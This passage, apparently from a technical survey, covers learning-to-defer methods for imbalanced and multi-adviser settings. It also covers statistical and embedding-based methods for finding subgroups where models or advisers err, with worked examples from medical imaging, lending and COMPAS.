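Deferral systems can favor one adviser as heavily as the routers in the previous section do. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with three synthetic advisers, each perfect on its own share of an image collection (70%, 20% and 10%). An existing method sent only 0.04% of images to the adviser that was best for 10% of them.

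Their alternative, called MILD, changes the loss used to train the router. If adviser k is the right choice for a case, the loss is

ln Σ exp((score of adviser j − score of adviser k)/ρₖ),

where the sum runs over all advisers j, including k. A smaller ρₖ makes it more costly to rank another adviser above k. In theory, ρₖ should be roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of training cases for which k is the right choice. An adviser who is best an eighth as often then gets a ρ half as large. With two advisers, ranking the wrong one a point too high costs 1.3 if ρ is 1 and 2.1 if ρ is 0.5.

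MILD sent 10.07% of the images to the adviser that was rarely the best choice, which was almost exactly the right share. But the error rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.7%. Each adviser was perfect on its own images, so the remaining errors came from sending images to the wrong adviser, even though the overall share was about right. On photographs of house numbers, the error rate fell further, from 4.7% to 2.5%.

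Cortes and colleagues also routed mathematics and history questions among three small language models. When only errors counted, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of questions. The existing method sent it 99.6% of questions and MILD sent it 83.3%, but their error rates were nearly the same, at 43.8% and 42.5%. When running each model also carried a penalty, the largest model was the best choice for 31.2% of questions. The existing method sent every question to the smallest model, while MILD sent 17.9% to the largest. The combined penalty for errors and computing was 0.93 with the existing method and 0.81 with MILD.

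The main results are average losses and the share of cases sent to each adviser, not errors for different groups of people. MILD could help a minority whose best adviser is rarely the best for others, but these results don't establish that it does.

### When more advisers make learning harder

Liu and colleagues found that adding an adviser often makes a system perform worse when the model and the deferral rule are trained together. This should never happen in a system that follows the ideal rule, because it can ignore any adviser who isn't useful.

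The usual joint loss treats deferral to each adviser as an extra possible answer, alongside the ordinary ones. For each training case it gives credit to the right answer and to every adviser who got the case right. If A is the sum of the advisers' accuracies on a case, an answer whose true probability is p gets a target of

p/(1 + A).

Suppose "ill" has a probability of 70% and "healthy" 30%. With one adviser who is right 80% of the time, the targets for the two answers are 39% and 17%, which are 22 points apart. With twenty such advisers, the targets are 4.1% and 1.8%, just over 2 points apart. Because this difference is so small, the model has trouble learning which answer is more likely.

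Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with synthetic advisers who each specialized in a few dog breeds. Increasing the number of advisers from four to twenty raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% when it was trained with one standard loss function, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another. The model still classified most photographs itself, so the harm to its accuracy outweighed the benefit of the extra expertise.

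The proposed remedy, PiCCE, credits only one adviser per training case, the one the system already scores highest among those who were right. This replaces A with the probability that at least one adviser is right, which can't exceed 1. In the example above, the targets then differ by at least 20 points, however many advisers there are. With PiCCE, the error rate on ImageNet stayed between 41% and 43%.

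The problem also appeared with real human advisers. On an image dataset called MiceBone, going from two advisers to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with a standard loss but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On Chaoyang, another image dataset, the error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.4% with the standard loss, and from 1.2% to 2.0% when PiCCE was paired with that loss.

These main results, like those on rarely chosen advisers, do not include errors for groups of people. The ImageNet figures also don't separate dogs from everything else, so it is unclear whether adding dog specialists made the system better on dogs and worse on other photographs. That comparison would matter if a hospital added specialists for one group of patients.

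## Finding weak regions from recorded features

To send each patient to the right adviser, a hospital needs to know where its advisers are weak. If its records include features such as age, sex and medical history, it can look for weak regions by comparing error rates between groups of patients. This is difficult because there are a great many possible groups, and most are small.

### Errors that cancel out

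The simplest audit works out an error rate for each named group. Suppose a model makes decisions about equal numbers of patients in four groups, with these error rates:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Men | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Everyone | 15% | 15% | 15% |

An audit by sex finds a 15% error rate for both women and men, and an audit by age finds the same rate for both age groups. Neither audit reveals that older women and younger men get wrong decisions five times as often as everyone else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and pointed out that it can arise by accident.

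Overall checks of a model's confidence can also hide errors in one group, as with the abstaining model in the previous section. In a controlled test from *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), overconfidence in one subgroup cancelled out underconfidence in the other at each confidence level.

Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but checking one feature at a time can still understate a problem. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, examined the COMPAS predictions of reoffending. The false positive rate was 8.8% overall, 15.0% for African-American men, and 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offenses.

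### Searching combinations of features

Software can check such combinations automatically. Most programs define each candidate group, called a slice, by a list of conditions, such as "female, 65 or over, diabetic". The program first divides numerical features into bands. It then tries each condition alone, then every pair, every triple and so on. Four features with five values each give 20 single conditions and 1,295 slices in all, and twenty such features give more than three quadrillion slices.

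Size limits make the search manageable. Adding a condition can't make a slice larger, so once a slice is too small, the program can skip every slice inside it. By default, SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) ignores slices smaller than 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. In an advertising dataset with about 76 million single conditions, only 209 were large enough. With this default, SliceLine also never examines a minority that makes up 0.5% of patients.

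SliceLine scores each remaining slice by

α(slice's error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α)(total cases / cases in slice − 1),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much high error matters compared with size. It reports the slices with the highest positive scores. Here are three invented slices from 10,000 cases with an overall error rate of 10%, scored with α = 0.95, as in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments:

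| Slice | Cases | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 2,000 | 20% | 0.75 |
| Women over 80 | 500 | 30% | 0.95 |
| An ethnic minority | 200 | 30% | −0.55 |

The minority's error rate is as high as that of the women over 80, but SliceLine won't report the group because it is too small. At this setting, a group with 2% of the cases needs an error rate about 3.6 times the average to get a positive score. Raising α to 0.99 would give the minority a score of 1.49, so an auditor who cares about small groups should try several values.

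SliceLine also uses the score to skip slices. If a slice has 600 cases and 30 errors, no slice inside it can have more than 30 errors. In this example, that means no slice inside it can get a positive score, so SliceLine skips them all. It skips only slices that can't make the final list, so it finds the true top scorers if the search runs to the end.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier program, Slice Finder, which compares each slice with all the other cases. The slice must pass a significance test, and its average loss must be higher by a minimum amount relative to how much losses vary between individuals. It lists slices with the fewest conditions first, and larger ones before smaller ones. On the census income data, its first result was married people, who made up almost half of the sample.

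Slice Finder stops searching within a slice once it finds a problem there, which keeps its results short but can miss the source of the errors. Pastor and colleagues' program, DivExplorer, checks every slice above a minimum size and ranks them by how far their error rates differ from the overall rate. Pastor and colleagues compared the two programs on artificial data with ten yes-or-no features, where false positives occurred only if the first three features all had the same value. No single feature revealed the pattern. DivExplorer found the two combinations of three values responsible, while Slice Finder with its default settings stopped at six pairs of values. Slice Finder found the right combinations after the researchers raised the minimum difference.

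A complete search can produce too many results to read. On the census data, DivExplorer listed 4,534 slices that each contained at least 5% of people. Many were near-duplicates. Dropping every slice with a condition that changed the false positive rate by 5 percentage points or less cut the list to 40.

### Decision trees and scan statistics

An auditor can also mark each decision as right or wrong and train a decision tree to predict which are wrong. The tree repeatedly splits the cases, using one feature at a time, so each case ends up in exactly one region. This is convenient for assigning different advisers to different regions, as a later section describes, but weak regions can overlap. In Chung and colleagues' tests with planted errors, searching all combinations located the affected cases more accurately than a tree did. In the census data, two of the tree's top five regions contained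 only seven and five people.

A tree can also fail on the four groups in the first table. Splitting by sex or age alone leaves an error rate of 15% on both sides. An algorithm that picks the best single split at each step may therefore not start with either, although splitting by both would separate the errors perfectly.

Scan statistics, which researchers also use to detect disease outbreaks, search a larger set of groups. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, allow a group to include several values of the same feature, such as "aged 20 to 29 or over 70". Four features with five values each then define nearly a million groups instead of 1,295. Their method compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. If pᵢ is the predicted risk for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't, a group's score is the largest value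 that any q can give to

ln(q) Σyᵢ − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ).

Here q multiplies the predicted odds for everyone in the group. Suppose the model gives each of 100 people a 30% risk, but 45 of them reoffend. The best q is 1.9 and the score is 5.0. A group twice as large with the same rates would score 10.0, so the score depends on both the size of the group and the size of the discrepancy.

The scan improves the group one feature at a time. It keeps the other features fixed and orders the chosen feature's values so that only a few combinations need checking. It repeats this for each feature until the score stops rising. This is fast, but it may not find the best group.

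On COMPAS, the scan found that the scores understated the risk for people with more than five prior offenses, whose predicted rate of reoffending was 60% and actual rate 72%. After correcting for prior offenses, Zhang and Neill found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanors whose predicted rate was 38% and actual rate 21%. They found no significant bias by race. This doesn't contradict Pastor and colleagues' result, because a group in which more people reoffend tends to get higher scores, so it can have more false positives even when its predicted risks are accurate.

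### Why no method can check every group quickly

Kearns and colleagues prove that looking for an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as finding a rule that predicts better than chance, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants, but approves 80% of one group that makes up a fifth of them. Someone who guesses "approved" for that group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 62% of the time. So a group that the bank treats differently provides a rule for predicting the bank's decisions, and a rule that predicts them well enough reveals such a group. To look for unusual false positive rates, an auditor does the same using only people for whom the correct decision is "no".

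Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can solve this problem for every dataset, even if each group is defined by just a list of conditions. Thirty yes-or-no features allow over a billion such lists. In practice, auditors limit the size of the groups and the number of conditions, or use an ordinary learning algorithm that often works but isn't guaranteed to. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. Such a search can find nothing even when an unfairly treated group exists.

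Their fairness standard also gives little weight to small groups, because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A 40-point gap for 2% of people therefore counts the same as a 1.6-point gap for 50% of people.

### How many cases an audit needs

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard approximation for the number of cases needed from each of two groups:

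N = ½ × [(z₁ + z₂)/(arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂)]²,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. To tell an error rate of 20% from one of 10%, an auditor needs about 200 cases per group.

This calculation is for a single planned comparison. An auditor who tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level will get about 50 false alarms even if all the groups have the same error rate. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 1,000. This raises z₁ to 4.06 and the number of cases needed to about 600 per group.

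If a minority makes up 2% of patients, a random sample needs about 10,000 patients to include 200 from the minority, and 30,000 to include 600. Comparing the minority with everyone else in the sample roughly halves these totals, because the error rate for such a large group can be estimated very precisely. But if the auditor wants to compare missed diagnoses and only one patient in ten is ill, the totals are ten times larger, since only ill patients count. Deliberately selecting extra minority patients requires a much smaller sample, if the records allow it.

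Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates what share of a group of a given size must get an unfavorable decision before the result is significant. If a system rejects 10% of all applicants, the chance that it rejects every member of a typical group of four is about 1 in 10,000. Even that result isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups.

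### Separating real patterns from chance

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups, whereas Bonferroni tries to avoid even one. The auditor ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if chance alone were at work. With 1,000 groups and a 10% limit, the first ten are all flagged if the tenth p-value is at most 0.001. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, since in a very large dataset even a trivial gap is significant. Slice Finder uses a method that doesn't require the number of tests in advance and allows stricter or looser tests as discoveries come in.

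Another safeguard is to look for patterns in one half of the data and check them in the other. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this with a method called JANUS, which also shuffles the features randomly among the cases to show how large a difference chance can produce. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about linked tables, some of which needed a long chain of lookups. Its error rate was 67 percentage points higher for long chains in the first half of the data and 48 points higher in the second. The pattern was real, but the first figure probably overstated it, as often happens when the same data are used both to find a pattern and to measure it.

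On two public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but neither JANUS nor several standard tests confirmed any of the patterns the researchers chose to check. Sagadeeva and Boehm had argued that false discoveries are unlikely because SliceLine returns a short list of fairly large slices, which people then inspect. The new result is a reason to test that list on fresh data.

The benchmarks could still have weak regions. In simulated audits with 115 to 160 cases, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. With 150 to 160 cases, the difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. JANUS also gave more false alarms than the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when both used the same check on the second half of the data, so Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice.

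*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests only whether a combination of features has an effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. In test data with no such effects, its method flagged an average of 0.09 out of 738 subgroups, while a simpler method that looks at single attributes flagged 66. In tests of 13 open language models with descriptions of invented Indian users, the new method flagged only 3% of subgroups. The models may still have treated some of the other 97% badly. For example, if being a woman and being old each add 10 percentage points to someone's error rate, older women have an extra 20 points of error, but the method isn't designed to flag them because the combination itself adds nothing.

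Chance can also make a remedy look effective. *CIFA* (2026) audits face-analysis models on combinations of demographic groups and contextual attributes, applies a remedy to the groups with the worst results, and then repeats the audit. If the second audit uses new photographs, those groups will probably do better even if the remedy did nothing, because their first results were partly bad luck. Testing the models from before and after the remedy on the same new photographs avoids this mistake.

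### Pooling evidence from related groups

An auditor with only a few cases from a group can borrow information from similar groups. The pooled estimate is

w × (the group's own error rate) + (1 − w) × (the average of related groups),

where

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance from chance).

The same formula pulled students' predicted ability towards the average in Khani and Liang's example. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 6 of 20 patients from one small ethnic group, or 30%. Related groups average 12%, and their true rates typically differ from that average by 5 percentage points. With 20 patients, w is about 0.32 and the pooled estimate is 18%. If the model had misdiagnosed 60 of 200, w would be 0.83 and the estimate 27%.

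Pooling reduces false alarms, but it can hide the problem the audit is meant to find. If the small group's true error rate is 30%, an estimate of 18% is far too low, and estimates for smaller groups are pulled more strongly towards the average. A pooled estimate is therefore better for deciding where to collect more data than for declaring a group safe. The estimate also depends on which related groups are pooled. In the first table, pooling older women with all women and all older patients would bring back the misleading 15%.

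Zhang and Neill's scan combines evidence by merging neighboring groups whose outcomes differ from the predictions in the same direction. They tested it on artificial data with planted errors affecting 100 people. When they spread these errors over several related combinations of feature values, the scan detected a problem about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a regression that treated each combination separately.

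### Biased labels

All these audits compare an adviser's answers with recorded answers, or labels, that are supposed to be correct. If the labels contain the adviser's own mistakes, the audits will miss them.

Suppose doctors label photographs of a skin disease, and a model learns from their labels. Of 100 ill patients with dark skin, the doctors recognize the disease in 70. The model flags 65 of those 70 and none of the other 30. Of 100 ill patients with light skin, the doctors recognize the disease in 95, and the model flags 88 of those and none of the other five. Measured against the doctors' labels, the model misses 7% of ill patients in both groups, but it actually misses 35% of those with dark skin and 12% of those with light skin.

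Adding photographs labeled by the same doctors would only make the wrong answer more precise. The auditor needs a measurement that doesn't share the doctors' weakness, such as a biopsy. The intensive-care study of oximeters could reveal missed cases of low oxygen because it compared the devices with blood samples rather than with each other. Such a measurement isn't always available. COMPAS data, for instance, include only the new offenses that become known, so if police watch one group more closely, more of its offenses enter the records. A prediction that repeats this difference will look accurate.

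### Outcomes seen only after approval

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In this invented example, the two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay a loan | 800 | 800 |
| Get a loan | 800 | 400 |
| Get a loan and repay it | 760 | 380 |
| Get no loan but would have repaid | 40 | 420 |
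| Default rate among borrowers | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all applicants | 8% | 44% |

The bank's records show a default rate of 5% in both groups, and the 420 good applicants from group B that it rejected don't appear as errors. This partial feedback, described earlier, affects the audit as well as the learning system.

Without further information, the auditor can only calculate a range for each group's error rate. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the error rate is 4% for group A and 2% for group B. If all of them would have repaid, it is 24% and 62%. These ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell from the records which group gets worse decisions. Assuming that rejected applicants resemble approved ones with the same recorded features would narrow the ranges, but the assumption fails if loan officers also use information they don't record.

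Random exploration provides direct evidence. If the bank approved, at random, one in twenty of the people it would otherwise reject, it would lend to 30 more people from group B, and about 21 of them would repay. That would be enough to reveal a serious problem, although a repayment rate estimated from 30 people could easily be off by 15 percentage points. In a hospital, doctors could take a random sample of the patients a model classifies as healthy and give them the same diagnostic test as the patients it flags.

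## Finding weak regions in images and text

An X-ray taken from front to back makes the heart look larger than one taken from back to front. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 images to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. It caught 46% of enlarged hearts in front-to-back images and 59% in back-to-front images. They could compare the two because their dataset records the angle. But many other features that affect accuracy, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray or the dialect of a message, often aren't recorded, so the searches in the previous section can't use them.

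Slice discovery methods search the images or texts themselves. A neural network turns each case into a vector, or list of numbers, and the method looks for clusters of similar cases where the model being tested makes many errors.

### The three steps of Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that many later ones extend or use for comparison. For ordinary photographs, its first step turns each image into a vector using CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text. Similar images get similar vectors, and a phrase gets a vector close to those of the images it describes. If the vectors don't capture what distinguishes a weak region, the later steps can't find it. CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly, so the researchers trained other networks for them on X-rays and radiologists' reports.

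The second step forms the clusters. Each cluster has a typical vector, a mix of correct answers and a mix of predictions. A case with vector v, correct answer y and prediction ŷ belongs to cluster j in proportion to

(size of j) × P(v | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ,

where γ sets how much answers and predictions count compared with appearance. Suppose two clusters are equally large, and a photograph of an ill patient whom the model declared healthy looks five times more typical of the first. In the first cluster 20% of patients are ill, in the second 80%, and the model declares 90% healthy in both. The answers and predictions then favor the second cluster by four to one. With γ = 1 the photograph goes mainly to the first cluster (5 to 4), and with γ = 2 mainly to the second (16 to 5).

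If γ is too high, a cluster can fill up with unrelated errors, and if it is too low, a cluster can contain similar images that the model may handle well. *AIA²* (2026) similarly argues for using both meaning and predictions to cluster text, because clustering by meaning alone ignores the model's behavior and clustering by predictions alone mixes unrelated texts. Domino forms 25 clusters and reports those where predictions differ most from the correct answers.

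The third step describes each cluster in words. Domino averages the cluster's vectors, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks from a long list of phrases the one whose vector best matches the result. It can't pick a phrase that isn't on the list, and a phrase can fit the images without explaining the errors.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a model was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on a known group. Domino accurately identified the group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, because the models could have other weak regions that nobody had labeled. With photographs, Domino's first choice of description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings,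 depending on the type of weakness.

For models misled by a clue, the much simpler method of sorting cases into true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives sometimes did better. This makes sense for the chest-drain shortcut, because most of the patients a model misses have no drain, so the group of missed patients is already close to the weak region.

### Discovered groups and recorded groups

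Bissoto and colleagues applied a similar method to their heart model and found 15 groups. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded features such as age, race and angle. The model detected 10% to 98% of enlarged hearts depending on the discovered group, compared with 39% to 60% depending on the recorded group.

The method itself probably produces part of this contrast. It uses the model's predictions to form clusters, so it can put the patients the model flagged into one group. In the least accurate group, the model caught 98% of enlarged hearts but also flagged 98% of normal ones. These patients mainly have the model's prediction in common, which doesn't help a hospital identify what kind of patient to watch for.

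Other groups were more informative. One with 76% accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers could recognize this only because someone had separately labeled pacemakers in 200 of the test images. The way the X-ray was taken explained the groups best. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and only one ethnic category was significantly associated with any group. An audit of discovered groups therefore can't replace comparing demographic groups directly where the records allow it.

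Some groups remained unexplained. Two of them had similar recorded features, yet the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that discovered groups can be hard to interpret clinically. Someone with medical expertise then has to examine the images and work out what they have in common.

### Using reports and technical data

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each X-ray. They trained models with three kinds of planted weakness and measured precision at 10, the percentage of a cluster's ten most typical cases that belong to the planted group:

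| Information used | Misleading clue | Group rare in training | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Images and technical data | 64 | 76 | 69 |
| Reports and technical data | 55 | 85 | 74 |
| Technical data only | 54 | 91 | 36 |
| All errors, without clustering | 47 | 30 | 67 |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks because the technical data recorded the angle that defined the weak group. With wrong training labels, clustering often did no better than listing all the errors, and with technical data alone, more than half of the runs produced no usable cluster.

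The reports also helped to explain the clusters. The method picks out words that are more common in reports on misclassified images than in reports on correctly classified ones. For the misleading clue, the presence of medical devices, it found words such as "tube" and "line". For the group with wrong labels, it found "portable", which in practice indicates an X-ray taken from front to back.

### Using the model's own concepts

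Domino's descriptions come from a separate network, so they may have little to do with why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base their diagnosis on those predictions. CB-SLICE selects the concepts that most affect the model's answers and clusters only the misclassified cases. It describes each cluster by the concepts that would do most to move a case out of the cluster if their values changed.

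On four image datasets, CB-SLICE's precision at 10 was between 78% and 100%, while Domino's on the same models was between 41% and 86%. In one of them, Waterbirds, which was also used in the earlier abstention experiments, the background is a misleading clue. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed over water, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. CB-SLICE traced one cluster of errors to size. The model had misclassified whether these land birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

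These explanations can also suggest a remedy. If the model gets the concepts wrong, it needs to learn to recognize them better. If it gets them all right but still gives the wrong answer, that combination of concepts may be rare in the training data, and more examples of it should help.

The main drawback is that someone has to list and label the concepts first. The bird dataset had labels for 112 body features. A weak region that depends on something nobody listed can stay hidden, as it can in a search of recorded features. The explanations also apply only to concept bottleneck models. A hospital could train one to investigate its data, but that model's errors might differ from those of the doctors and models the hospital uses.

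### Testing possible explanations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start with possible explanations for errors, reversing the usual order. The method uses a language model to list conditions that might cause errors in detecting objects, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Some conditions come from general knowledge and others from captions of sample images. A model that can process images then scores how well each object fits a condition, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps the condition if the error rate rises with the score. For example, if the error rate rises from 10% at a score of 0.6 to 30% at a score of 1, the slope is 0.5, above the required 0.2.

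This test is fairly lenient. It uses the steepest slope in any stretch of the scores, and a stretch may contain as few as five objects, so a steep slope could occur by chance. However, a version with a stricter correlation test performed about equally well, even with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons.

For their benchmark, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to a similar list for another task. GH-ESD produced 102 explanations, which covered 90% of the known kinds, and 74% of the explanations matched one of them. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a method that combines simple tags instead. Its 3,666 groups covered 71% of the known kinds, and 36% of the groups matched one. Precision at 10 was 73% for GH-ESD and 63% for HiBug2.

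Both methods would probably raise more false alarms in practice, because the researchers removed all errors outside the known groups. A language model also judged which explanations matched. Precision was 62% with suggestions from general knowledge alone and 21% with suggestions from captions alone. GH-ESD therefore seems better at confirming problems people could anticipate than at finding surprising ones.

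### Asking people for a few labels

People can also help by checking individual cases. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program starts with a few cases that a person has marked as inside or outside a group. It then repeatedly selects the case whose membership is most uncertain, gets a label for it, and updates its model of the group. The researchers tested this on online comments, using vectors from inside the language model Llama 3.1. With 250 of a possible 12,504 labels, the program classified comments as inside or outside a group defined by the reaction "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy.

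That figure is hard to judge without knowing the group's size. If the group contained 15% of comments, a program that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough to recognize groups such as "female" and "Christian", but recognition of reaction groups such as "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000. This approach could help an auditor who suspects that a model handles some dialect badly and knows someone who can recognize that dialect, but it is less useful if nobody has such a suspicion.

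### Finding where one model beats another

The methods so far look for a single model's faults, but choosing an adviser requires knowing where one adviser does better than another.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for such differences between language models. They represented each of about 80 million words of text by 768 numbers for its context, plus the probability that each of two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each word's numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns, learned 3,000 patterns. The researchers kept a pattern if one model typically gave its words a clearly higher probability, then used another language model to help describe what those words had in common.

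The usual overall measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had perplexities within 0.1 of each other, yet these pairs showed the most differences of any in the study. OLMo predicted some separators, such as commas and semicolons, better than Llama did, while Llama was better with quotation marks and tabs. In both families, the larger model predicted vernacular and other nonstandard spellings better than the smaller one.

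Like adviser B in the earlier examples, the chat version of the smaller Llama model was worse on average but better in many areas. Its perplexity was 13.9, much worse than the original's 9.9, but it did better on 17 of the 26 patterns that separated the two models.

Six of eight predictions based on the patterns also held when the models wrote freely; for example, Llama used more tabs. But the evaluation was mostly qualitative, and predicting the next word is different from answering a question correctly, so a model that predicts vernacular spellings well may still give poor advice to people who use them. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison between two versions of one system to find groups of tasks on which an update made the system worse.

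A discovered region can guide the choice of adviser only if the system can recognize that a new case belongs to it. Domino sorts cases partly by their correct answers, CB-SLICE clusters only errors, and BehaviorBox uses the probability of the word that came next. A hospital has none of this information when a new patient arrives. It could sort patients by their image vectors alone, probably less accurately, or start recording the feature mentioned in the region's description, such as a pacemaker. Either would add to the expertise context.

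### Do the groups mean what people think they mean?

A method that searches for errors can give a misleading picture of a group. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that recognizes 90% of zebras photographed with people. If a method collects only the other 10%, someone looking at those images could conclude that the model always fails when people are present.

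They also built artificial images of simple shapes and trained models to fail on specific combinations, such as a square with a circle. Because they knew every weak region, they could count false discoveries as well as misses, which is rarely possible with real images. Success in finding the weak regions depended on how many a model had and which features defined them.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions from groups of images. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers collected images that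 fit each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Domino also usually ranked above PlaneSpot on a benchmark of 886 settings in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), but a newer method beat both.

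Researchers often judge a group by its coherence, meaning how well one description fits its members. In Johnson and colleagues' study, coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct only 60% of the time, about the same rate as for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students described each group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups.

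A description of a weak region is a hypothesis to check on all the cases that fit it, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for gathering such cases. Later user studies have not established how often the descriptions are right. The study in *HiBug2* asked four participants which of two methods they preferred, but did not check whether their conclusions were correct.

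Discovered groups can still help improve a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used GH-ESD to find that detectors performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, then gave such images more weight in further training. This raised a standard detection score for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary further training raised it to 28.6.

### Small groups

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that discovery generally worked less well for rare groups, which made up 1% to 10% of a class, than for other weak groups, whichever vectors they used. In Liu, Bhatia and Fetit's experiment with wrong labels, the weak group made up 20% of the test images, a much larger share than many real minorities make up. Results improved for every type of information when they raised the share to 30%. They attribute the difficulty with smaller groups partly to the clustering, which favors large clusters.

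Some methods also exclude or penalize small groups by design. Spotlight, an earlier method, ignores groups below a minimum size, which its developers recommend setting at 2% of the data. CB-SLICE ranks clusters by a score that it multiplies by

1 − e^(−N/τ),

where N is the cluster's size and τ is a setting. If τ is 50, a cluster of 200 errors keeps 98% of its score, while a cluster of 10 keeps only 18%. This reduces false alarms, but it can also push a small minority's errors to the bottom of the list.

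Published scores can hide the problem if the test data contain unusually many cases from the weak group. On the bird photographs, Domino's precision at 10 was 100% in *GH-ESD* but between 53% and 72% in *CB-SLICE*. Konforti and colleagues chose test data in which birds in unusual surroundings were as rare as in training. This may explain part of the difference, although the two studies also used different models and settings.

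Johnson and colleagues' results leave out the rarest groups too. They could not test 44 of the students' 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each. These experiments also don't show whether discovery works equally well for different groups of people. Eyuboglu and colleagues raise that question, noting that vectors learned from images and text on the web may reflect social biases.

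Clustering only the errors may help, since large clusters of correct answers then can't crowd out a small group. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit tried this for weak groups that made up 5% of the data, and precision more than doubled with every type of information except technical data alone, though they ran the experiment only once.

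## Weighting advisers differently in each region

A hospital can trust different advisers for different patients without first working out which kinds of patients each adviser judges poorly. When a patient arrives, the hospital's software can look up the most similar past patients and follow the advisers that were right about them, regardless of the advisers' overall records. Researchers call this dynamic classifier selection if the software picks one adviser for each case, and dynamic ensemble selection if it picks several and combines their answers.

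### Trusting whoever did best on similar cases

*META-DES* (Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues, 2018) reviews several rules of this kind. The simplest is to follow the adviser who was most accurate on the neighbors, the K past cases most similar to the new one. Another rule uses only some of the neighbors. If an adviser says the new patient is ill, the rule counts how many of the ill neighbors that adviser recognized as ill.

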